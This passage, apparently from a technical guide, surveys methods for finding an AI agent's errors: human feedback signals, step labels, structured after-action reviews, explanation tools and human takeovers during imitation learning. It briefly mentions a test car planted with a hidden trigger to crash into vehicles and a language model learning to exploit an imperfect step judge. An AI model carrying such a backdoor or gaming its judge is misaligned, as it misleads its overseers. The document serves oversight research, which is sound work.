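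The way a clip ends also affects the reviewer's answer. Assmus and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal. People prefer a clip of it moving towards the goal to one of it moving away, even if the average distance is the same, because they imagine what happens next. Their model therefore adds the expected future reward at the end of the clip to the sum of rewards in the clip. A reviewer of driving may give a very different answer if a clip stops just before the car blocks an ambulance than if it stops three seconds earlier, although the car's mistake is the same.

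Comparing more clips leaves two problems unsolved. First, comparisons don't show whether either clip is acceptable. Reviewers can still prefer one clip when the car blocks an ambulance in both. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the data can't determine which rewards correspond to acceptable behavior. Second, if the car's observations don't include the ambulance's flashing lights, a reward model that receives only those observations can't take the lights into account, even if every reviewer saw them.

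Acceptability labels deal with the first problem and the ambiguity about steps. Marking the lane change acceptable and the next action unacceptable rules out version 2. A team that already has many comparisons could fit several sets of rewards to them, find the steps where these disagree, and ask for labels only on those steps.

### Good-or-bad signals

With a good-or-bad signal, the reviewer watches the agent and presses a button to approve or disapprove. The standard method for learning from such signals is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. It treats each signal as a judgement of what the agent has just done, because it assumes that an attentive person has already considered the long-term consequences. A program learns to predict the person's signal for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The program doesn't learn from periods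 when the person presses nothing, because the person may have stopped paying attention, so silence in a review should not count as approval either.

People take time to react, so the program has to work out which action a signal refers to. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution for the delay. If f(x) is the density of a delay of x seconds, then the share of the credit for an action that began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it is:

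credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so people could judge each placement and their feedback didn't need to be spread over several actions. For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that feedback was equally likely to arrive after any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which spreads each signal over about three actions.

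*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a wider range, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, for an agent that learned the Atari game Bowling directly from the screen. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than its human trainers. For a car that makes two decisions a second, the same range would spread one press of the "bad" button over eight decisions, none with more than 13% of the credit. Over many presses, the action being criticized can still stand out because it is the one the presses have in common, but an error that comes up once or twice in a review produces too few presses for this. It is better to use the press to mark the place in the recording, then go back and label the actions just before it.

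### Praise depends on what came before

Knox and Stone suspected that people would raise their standards as an agent improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether feedback depends on the agent's current policy by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

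Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, and every dog took the detour in the third. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The first step of the third round was identical for everyone, but the average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

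MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. The table shows this for a car near an ambulance, using the values from the earlier example plus a third, invented option.

| Action | Action value | Advantage if the car usually drives on | Advantage if the car usually pulls over |
|---|---|---|---|
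| Drive on | −40 | 0 | −46 |
| Slow down but stay in the way | −10 | +30 | −16 |
| Pull over | 6 | +46 | 0 |

A reviewer who has watched the car ignore ten ambulances may approve when it finally slows down, even though it is still blocking the road. This approval makes sense as encouragement for a learner. MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method, COACH, that treats each feedback signal as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. But in a record of errors, the same approval would hide an unacceptable action.

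This is a particular problem when a team reuses old labels. Suppose it collected good-or-bad signals on an early version of the car and now uses them to check a much better version. Some of the old approvals meant "better than usual", so the team would accept actions that today's reviewers would reject. If it pools old and new signals, approval and disapproval of the same action may cancel out and look like random noise. Teams should therefore record, for each label, the policy version and the clips the reviewer had already seen. They should also have current reviewers relabel a sample of the old cases before relying on the rest.

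The effect may be weaker in formal reviews than in the dog experiment, where the scale of treats, scolding and mild electric shocks invited people to teach. Reviewers' answers should depend less on the agent's history when they are asked whether an action meets a written standard, but MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this.

### Signals from the brain

People also react involuntarily to an agent's mistakes. A fraction of a second after someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic change in voltage called an *error-related potential*. Xu and colleagues trained a program to detect it in people watching simple games. In a maze game, the program was right for 77% of errors of commission, where the agent moved to a wrong square, and 72% of errors of omission, where it wrongly stayed put. Failing to pull over is closer to an omission, so it might be among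 the harder errors to detect.

The program correctly classified about 73% of wrong actions and 70% of correct ones. These rates are much better than those of the people pressing keys, but they would still produce many false alarms in a review. If 50 of 1,000 actions were errors, the program would flag about 37 of them along with 285 correct actions, so only about 11% of the flagged actions would be errors. Research on training robots this way has also relied partly on simulation. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) simulated the feedback for a new policy using recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes.

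### Step labels for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between judging a whole run and judging its steps. An *outcome label* records whether the final answer was right, and a *process label* records whether one step of the reasoning was right. In an early study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that training with either kind of label led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school-level math problems, but getting the reasoning right as well required process labels or a reward model that imitated them.

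A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a clearer advantage on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 labels on individual steps from human reviewers, who stopped at the first mistake in each solution. A model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from a large set of candidates for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on outcomes.

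Training has since moved back towards rewarding outcomes where a program can check them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 largely on whether final answers were correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts, because steps are hard to define, human labels are expensive, and a model can learn to exploit an imperfect judge of its steps. A common, cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from there many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that this gave worse results than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge, partly because a model can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

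A middle option is to ask for comparisons of short segments. Assmus and colleagues used such comparisons to fine-tune language models and to control simulated robots. Their method beat the alternatives in most settings, and by more on longer tasks, but the methods also differed in ways other than the length of what they compared.

Outcome labels are unsuitable for finding errors. They are easy to collect and often good enough for training, since a model can try millions of problems and the effects of individual mistakes average out. But a reviewer with one failed run of 60 tool calls learns from the outcome only that something went wrong. A successful run can also contain a violation, as Cao and colleagues found with customer-service agents, and the reviewer may see no reason to look closer.

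## Running a structured review of an agent's decisions

After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) gives reviewers a fixed series of questions about each of the agent's decisions. If a team just played its chosen clips and asked reviewers to report anything that looked wrong, each reviewer would have to invent a method while watching, and two people might reach different verdicts on the same agent only because they worked differently.

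### The seven steps

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. A session leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why, and how to do better next time. Hospitals, fire services and transport organisations later adopted the method, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate benefit overall. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* so that one person can assess an AI agent with a facilitator's help.

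| Step | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the domain and how the review works |
| 2. Explain the objective | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. What was supposed to happen? | The reviewer writes down what should happen next, before seeing it |
| 4. What happened? | The reviewer watches the agent and describes what it did |
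| 5. Why did it happen? | The reviewer suggests a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then sees the agent's explanation |
| 6. What should change? | The reviewer suggests improvements and decides whether to trust the agent with such decisions |
| 7. Draw overall lessons | The reviewer looks back over all the decisions |

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. In the ambulance example, the facilitator pauses the recording when the siren becomes audible, and the reviewer writes "pull over". The recording resumes, and the reviewer writes "it kept its speed and stayed in lane". Under "why", they might guess that the car didn't recognise the ambulance, then check this against whatever the car can display about its predictions. Writing the expectation down first gives the reviewer something to compare the action with. Otherwise, they could easily accept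 the car's decision because the drive looked smooth and confident.

Dodge and colleagues first tried this with 11 students. Each session had about 30 minutes of introduction, 50 minutes of reviewing and 25 minutes of closing questions. The students reviewed eight decisions from a game, covering every third decision and the last one, and spent five to seven minutes on each. Many reported that the structure kept their thinking organised, but this trial had no comparison group.

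### A controlled experiment with 65 players

Khanna and colleagues then tested whether the process helps people find faults. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. They assigned each person by coin flip to review with AAR/AI (33 people) or without it (32 people).

Everyone watched a replay of the same game, which the researchers had built with the StarCraft II engine. Two AI players fight along two lanes. At each of up to 40 decision points, they buy buildings that produce three kinds of troops: marines, banelings and immortals. Each kind beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's two bases.

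The agent under review chose its purchases with a *search tree*. It took its 20 most promising purchases, paired each with the opponent's 10 most promising replies, and predicted the state of the game after each pair. It then looked one more decision ahead in the same way, with fewer options, and estimated its chance of winning from each final predicted state. It picked the purchase with the highest estimated chance of winning if the opponent replied as well as possible. Both groups saw the same explanation, a diagram of part of this tree that showed five of the 20 purchases, the predicted states and the estimated chances of winning.

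The participants had to find ten faults in the diagram, five at each of two decision points. Half were wrong predictions of the next state, and half were wrong estimates of who would win. The faults were real, but the researchers had exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions had rarely noticed the subtlest ones.

One fault was that the agent predicted a more than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine building, but a 0.1% chance if it bought two. One extra cheap building can't turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss. A reviewer can spot this kind of fault without knowing anything about neural networks, by comparing the predicted outcomes of similar purchases.

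Both groups had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, predicted the agent's next move at each pause, and described what it then did. They spent 10 to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why the agent acted as it did and what they would change, first for the decision and then for each problem they reported. They could label each problem in their own words, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

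Khanna and colleagues awarded up to one point for locating each fault and up to one for describing it, and a perfect score was 20. Recall was points divided by 20, and precision was points divided by twice the number of reports. Someone who earned 5 points with 13 reports would have a recall of 25% (5/20) and a precision of 19% (5/26).

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
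| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large and statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision only just reached significance (p = 0.046), but it matters that precision didn't fall, because people who report twice as many problems could easily be less accurate. The AAR/AI group also did better on all ten faults. Khanna and colleagues describe the group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The group's average recall was about three times as high.

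### How far the result goes

Even the better group averaged only 4.7 points out of 20, the equivalent of locating and fully describing just over two of the ten faults. The other group averaged 1.6 points, or less than one fault. Scores were this low even though the researchers had exaggerated all but one of the faults and cut the diagram down to a section that contained all ten. The unexaggerated fault was a single missing marine in a lane where the predictions should have been identical, and nobody in the group without AAR/AI found it. More time would probably have helped, as the sessions lasted only two hours.

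Precision is harder to interpret. Most reports did not match the ten faults, but they were not necessarily all wrong. A second report of the same fault earned no extra points but still counted as a report, and the agent may have had faults that were not on the list. Participants also used labels such as "no problem" 70 times to record that they had checked something and found nothing wrong. In an ordinary review, someone would have to spend time checking all 13 reports from each reviewer.

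The experiment also can't show which part of AAR/AI helped, because the extra questions, the labels and the rule about finishing each row were tested together. People in the AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on the task. The row rule alone may account for much of the benefit, since it stops reviewers from skipping parts of the diagram. People whose labels referred to game concepts, counting or the agent's predictions tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.5, but this may be because better reviewers write better labels. Until somebody tests the parts separately, it makes sense to adopt all of them.

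A more basic limit is that participants looked for wrong predictions in a readable diagram rather than unacceptable actions in a recording. Many policies, including most that map camera images directly to steering, have no such diagram. The questions still work for them, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

Khanna and colleagues gave both groups the same explanations, so their experiment measures only the effect of the process. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues varied the explanations while all 22 participants used AAR/AI. One group saw the tree with its predicted states, while the other saw only the possible purchases and a score for each. The group that saw the tree made nine fault reports based on the explanation, and the other group made four.

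The content of the reports is more informative than these small numbers. People who saw only scores used all four of their reports to question the agent's strategy, such as why it hadn't spent all its money. People who saw the tree could also point out predictions that hadn't come true. But a detailed explanation can make people overconfident. In the first study, several students felt sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two steps ahead.

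Experts can use the same kind of tree to find faults. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five people who had built the agent and its software spent about four hours on 13 games that it had lost. They found predictions of troops that no building could have produced, impossible predictions that a base would regain health, and a case where the agent went on planning after its own base should have been destroyed.

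The team then wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for the health fault, and found it just before the defeat in four of the games. A script like this can count how often a fault that one person noticed occurs, and it can check far more decisions than any reviewer could. The case study had no comparison group and no list of known faults, so we can't tell from it what share of the faults the experts found.

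*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of explanations, with 70 participants. The agents had learned to make coffee in a simple game world where nothing moved. The researchers then made the agents fail by removing, moving or blocking an object, and asked participants to identify the change. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. For example, if the generated image shows a stove where the snapshot shows empty floor, the missing stove probably caused the failure.

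Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People with the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They were also more satisfied and found the task less demanding, and both groups took about the same time.

This is good evidence that an explanation can help people find the cause of a failure, but the participants didn't have to find the error itself. They knew that every run had failed, and the researchers had made sure that one snapshot showed the moment the agent went off course. The images also raised people's trust even though the agents had just failed in all four scenarios, so trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps a reviewer.

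Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, came closer to testing detection. They overrode an agent's choices at ten moments in a driving task and asked seven developers to report abnormal decisions. Their tool explained each decision in a sentence, and developers could edit what the agent had observed to see whether its action changed. The developers found 87% of the overridden decisions with this tool, and 66% with a simpler tool trained to imitate human-written explanations.

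The developers also reported 33 decisions that the researchers had not altered, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. Counting those 27 as correct makes 88 of the 94 reports right, a precision of 94%, compared with 65% without this check. The same seven developers used both tools, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Overridden decisions may also be unusually easy to find, because they don't come from the policy and the policy's explanation may visibly fail to fit them, whereas in a real blind spot the action and the explanation would usually agree.

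### Letting reviewers test their guesses

Reviewers can also investigate a suspected fault by requesting more clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) describes a tool that lets people use menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The tool translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded runs for matches. In a first study, 38 people without special training answered six questions about such requests. On four of the six questions, about 90% of them answered correctly.

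The second study compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips by importance. Amitai and colleagues gave a simulated car a hidden trigger. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this behavior and guessed the trigger. Eight then checked their guesses with ASQ-IT, and the other five used a list of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

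Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With so few people, chance could easily produce this difference. Average scores rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS, but the scoring changed in between. At first, people could earn 2 points by listing the right trigger among several guesses, while the final answer had to be a single guess. Several HIGHLIGHTS users started with 2 points, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall to 1.

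How people worked is more useful than the scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected the correct trigger and requested clips of the car above another car in lane 2, then above another car in any lane, and then in lane 2 generally. Each request could have proved the guess wrong. HIGHLIGHTS users had to hope that a suitable clip would come up, and three of the five abandoned a correct guess for a vaguer one. ASQ-IT users were clearly more satisfied, but it is still unclear whether they were better at finding faults.

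Across these studies, explanations sometimes improved error detection and diagnosis as well as satisfaction. The gains were clearest when the explanation included something people could check, such as a predicted state or an image of what the agent expected. Satisfaction alone is weak evidence that an explanation helps, because most people preferred text summaries to video but did no better with them.

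An explanation can expose a missing input if the reviewer has another source of information. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently. Similarly, if an explanation mentions only a white car, a reviewer who has heard the siren can see that the agent may not be receiving sound.

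### Longer runs

For their experiment, Khanna and colleagues had already picked two decisions that contained faults. Someone reviewing a complete game, or an hour of driving, also has to choose which decisions to examine. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI to three levels: the whole run, single decisions, and the explanation of each decision. At the first level, the reviewer studies charts of the run and records on a "when" form which moments are worth investigating and why.

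They illustrate this with an imaginary reviewer and a real game that their agent lost. The reviewer sees the health of the agent's bottom base start to fall at decision 13. Another chart shows that the enemy's troops in that lane began to outnumber the agent's around decision 11. At that point, the agent had predicted that the enemy would buy one immortal, but it bought nine marines. The reviewer predicts that the agent will defend the bottom lane, then plays the recording and sees it buy troops for the top lane instead. The tree for that decision gives most of the options a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so the agent seems to have underestimated the threat.

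Working backwards from visible damage is quick, but it tends to miss errors that didn't lead to a loss. Lam and colleagues took a similar shortcut by reviewing decisions just before sudden drops in the agent's estimated chance of winning, and decisions where the estimates varied sharply between actions. If the agent has a blind spot, the estimate may not drop. For driving, it would be safer to choose moments using charts of independent measurements, such as siren audio or the distance to other vehicles, and to add a few moments at random.

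Reviewers may soon do more of this by asking a language model questions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a Minecraft session in which a person and an agent worked together, and lets the person question the model about what happened. The reviewer would still need to check the answers against the replay.

### Planting errors to measure a review

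Teams can estimate how many errors their reviews miss by planting known errors among the clips. Suppose a team plants 10, and the reviewers find 6 of them along with 12 errors that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, recall is about 60%, so there were about 20 unplanted errors and the reviewers missed about 8. If the planted errors are more obvious, the true number missed is higher. Real errors from an older version of the policy, exaggerated as little as possible, are therefore better than invented ones.

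Rachum and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an AI coding agent uses an explanation method to repair a deliberately broken policy. The score is how well the repaired policy performs. They include a condition with no explanation method, because a capable developer may find the fault just by reading the code. They have published the design but no results yet. Also, a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person.

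### A session protocol

In the following protocol, one reviewer goes through eight short clips in about an hour and 40 minutes. It combines steps from these studies with a few additions, and nobody has tested this exact combination.

1. Write down what counts as unacceptable, with examples. Include some clips with known errors and some without, and don't tell the reviewer how any run ended. Try out the whole session with a colleague first. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, describe weeks of such trials before the 65-person experiment.
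2. Spend 30 minutes explaining the task, the agent's objective and the controls, and work through a practice clip together. If the session is remote, ask simple questions about what is on the screen, as Dikkala and colleagues did, to check that the reviewer can see it and is paying attention.
3. Pause each clip just before the decision and ask, "What should the agent do next?" The reviewer writes down an answer.
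4. Play the decision and ask, "What did the agent do, and was it acceptable?" Save the answer before showing any explanation, so that a persuasive explanation can't change it unnoticed.
5. Ask, "Why do you think it did that?" Then show the explanation, if there is one. The reviewer compares its predictions with what happened next and with the predictions for similar actions.
6. Ask, "What should change?" The reviewer gives a better action and a short label for the type of problem, then finishes checking the clip before starting another. Allow about six minutes per clip.
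7. Use the last 20 minutes or so to ask in which situations the reviewer would let the agent act alone, and in which they would not.
8. Have a second person check every report without knowing which errors were planted. Calculate recall on the planted errors and precision on all reports. Where a confirmed error has a simple description, write a script to search the remaining recordings for it.

A completed record for the ambulance clip might look like this:

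| Question | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| What should happen next? | Pull over; there is a siren behind the car |
| What happened? | Kept its speed and stayed in lane |
| Acceptable? | No |
| Why, before the explanation? | Didn't notice the ambulance, or saw no room to stop |
| What did the explanation add? | It lists a "large white vehicle" and free space on the right |
| What should change? | Pull over into the free space |
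| Label | Emergency vehicle not recognised |
| Search for more cases | Siren on the audio track and no drop in speed within five seconds |

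## Stepping in while the policy is running

A reviewer who watches an agent live can take control before an error does any damage. The takeover also records roughly where the agent got into trouble and what the reviewer did about it. Most research on takeovers comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a policy by copying a person's demonstrations. This research addresses the problem that a policy's own errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, which are also the situations reviewers have to examine.

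### How small errors compound

Suppose a car learns from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. On the road, it steers slightly wrong and drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The recordings contain no driving that close to the kerb, so the car's next action is more likely to be wrong too and may take it closer still. A test that compared the car's actions with the driver's in the recorded scenes would miss this problem.

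Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that two of them had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost J of a whole run satisfies:

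J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. In a run of 200 steps with ε = 0.1%, the policy would make 0.2 wrong moves on average if each mistake affected only its own step, and about 19 if every move after the first mistake were also wrong. In a run of 400 steps, the figures would be 0.4 and about 70, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong moves in the second case.

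This is a worst case that some tasks reach and many don't. When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, a different training loss may remove the penalty for longer runs, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with run length, even in a physically stable system. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations avoid this exponential growth.

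### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a training method that collects the expert's answers in the situations the policy itself reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and a training algorithm fits a policy to the recorded situations and actions.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the action they would take in each of those situations.
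4. The algorithm trains a new policy on these answers together with all the earlier data.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can control a random share of the steps, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better policy never reaches. This share has to shrink towards zero over the rounds.

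In the driving example, the car drifts towards the kerb in step 2, and in step 3 the driver answers "steer left". Step 3 is also a kind of review, because an answer that differs from the policy's action may point to an error.

Ross and colleagues show that this can reduce the extra cost from order T²ε to order uTε, under several conditions. ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies reach during training, and at least one policy of the chosen type must keep it low. u is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks usually don't have.

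With T = 200, ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the main term of the new bound is 1, compared with 40 for the old one. But a car that can't tell ambulances from white vans doesn't meet the condition on ε, so more rounds won't help it.

### Letting the person decide

Step 3 is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. Under DAgger, they either turn a wheel that has no effect or share control with a policy that repeatedly takes over, which makes the steering seem to lag. People then tend to overcorrect, which makes their answers worse.

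HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the person choose when to step in. They watch the policy drive, take the wheel when they think the car has entered an unsafe situation, bring it back to a safe one, and return control. The algorithm trains the policy only on the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All methods started with 10,000 recorded human actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or further demonstrations. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, which the researchers suspect was caused by apparent steering lag.

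The takeovers were also used to set a warning threshold. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the "doubt" in a situation measured how much their outputs disagreed. The system logged the doubt at every takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the log, such as the last five of 20 takeovers. When doubt is above the threshold, the finished policy is likely to do badly.

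This turns a person's sense of danger into a number, but only for dangers that make the networks' outputs differ. Networks that were all trained on white vans will give similar outputs for an ambulance. If a person took over in that situation, the log would gain one low disagreement value, which the average would mostly hide. Kelly and colleagues also rule out tasks in which a person can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

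### What a takeover reveals about earlier steps

A log shows when a person took control, which usually isn't when the error happened. Suppose the car makes two decisions a second and should start pulling over at decision 24. The driver hears the siren, waits to see if the car will respond, and takes the wheel two seconds later, at decision 28. Decisions 24 to 27 were all errors. A policy trained only to copy the driver's actions learns nothing directly about those errors. If the training method instead treats every action the driver didn't override as good, the policy will learn to repeat them.

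Some methods treat a fixed number of steps before a person takes over as evidence of the failure. The right number depends on the person and the task. A short window can miss the error, while a long one includes actions that were fine.

People also step in before the policy has made an error. A driver who expects the car to fail to stop at a red light may brake first, and then nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself. Finding out requires running the policy again from the same point without the takeover, which is much easier with software agents than on a road.

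*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, over 24 runs and about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its values to judge both the robot's actions and the participants'.

The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. Progress over the last k steps predicted takeovers better. The researchers measured it as V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), where V(s) is the value of situation s under the reference policy. People tended to take over when V had stopped rising or had started to fall. In these tasks, they were mostly reacting to a lack of progress, and not necessarily to any single action.

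The participants' own actions were also worse than those of the reference policy and those in human demonstrations. Some differences were strategic, such as gripping an object from the left when the policy was learning to grip it from the right. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the robot's last action was wrong, and the person's replacement isn't necessarily better. The study had only eight participants and used a robot arm, so it's unclear how far this applies to driving, where one action can be dangerous immediately. As with good-or-bad signals, it is safer to treat the takeover as a marker in the recording and have the person label the actions just before it.

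### When nobody steps in

It is tempting to count every action that a supervisor leaves alone as acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that if a person chooses not to intervene, the robot's actions "were already good enough", and their training method learns from these silent stretches. But their own model of takeovers shows why silence can mean something else. In their model, people have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so they rely on what they expect it to do:

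P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take, and a′ is the action they expect from the robot, averaged over the possibilities they have in mind. The constant c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2) is about 2%.

For the ambulance, pulling over had a value of 6 and driving on had a value of −40. With an invented effort of c = 3, the formula gives these results for a car that is about to drive on:

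| Driver's belief that the car will pull over | Expected value of the car's action | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −17 | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 3.7 | 24% |
| 99% | 5.5 | 0.6% |

The car makes the same error in every row. A driver who has seen it behave well for months will almost never step in before the error, so the lack of intervention reflects their trust in the car. They may still react once the error is visible, if there is time.

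Korkmaz and Bıyık found that their method matched or beat the alternatives on four simulated tasks. However, the simulated people stepped in according to the same formula the method uses, which gives it an advantage. Learning from the times people don't step in may be useful in training, where a wrong assumption about a few actions can average out, but those actions may be the ones that matter in a review.

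Even when a supervisor is attentive, their not stepping in is only weak evidence that an action was correct. Suppose 5% of a policy's actions are errors. If a supervisor caught only 41.5% or 14.1% of them, as online workers did in Xu and colleagues' maze, and never stepped in needlessly, 3.0% or 4.3% of the actions they let through would still be errors. Supervisors' attention may also fade. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) notes that people who train robots give more positive than negative feedback, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may give less feedback over time.

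### Letting the agent ask for help

Human-gated takeover requires someone to watch all the time, which is impractical when a few people supervise many robots. The alternative is for the agent to request help, as the Waymo in Austin did when it asked about the school bus. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a well-known way of deciding when a robot should ask. It uses two measures:

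- *Novelty* is a sign that the situation is unlike the demonstrations. The system trains several policies on different random samples of the human data, computes the variance of their outputs for each component of the action, and averages these variances.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the policy will reach its goal from here. The estimate comes from a learned Q-function and gives less credit for reaching the goal later.

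The robot asks for help if either measure exceeds its threshold. The team chooses a target rate α, and the system sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of that measure's values in situations the robot has already visited. With α = 1% and 10,000 past situations, 100 of those situations exceed each threshold.

Suppose this gives thresholds of 20 for novelty and 0.70 for risk, and that five policies each suggest a steering angle in degrees:

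| | Tight gap between lorries | Flooded street | Ambulance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested angles | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | −10, 0, 5, 10, 20 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Novelty | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Risk | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Does the car ask? | Yes, because of risk | Yes, because of novelty | No |

A novelty check alone isn't enough. In the tight gap, the policies produce similar actions, but the manoeuvre often fails. Neither check flags the ambulance, and HG-DAgger's doubt measure didn't either. To catch it, the car would need another trigger for requesting help, such as a map of its blind spots learned from people's labels.

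Once the person has control, the robot takes over again only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past values. This stricter rule makes takeovers longer and less frequent. The reason for wanting that is in the formula for the supervisor's burden:

B = C × (L + I)

The burden is C × (L + I), where C is the expected number of takeovers per run, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes per takeover. Suppose each switch there and back takes 10 steps. Two takeovers of 20 actions each have a burden of 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 steps. Six takeovers of 5 actions each have a burden of 6 × (10 + 5) = 90 steps, even though the person takes only 30 actions instead of 40.

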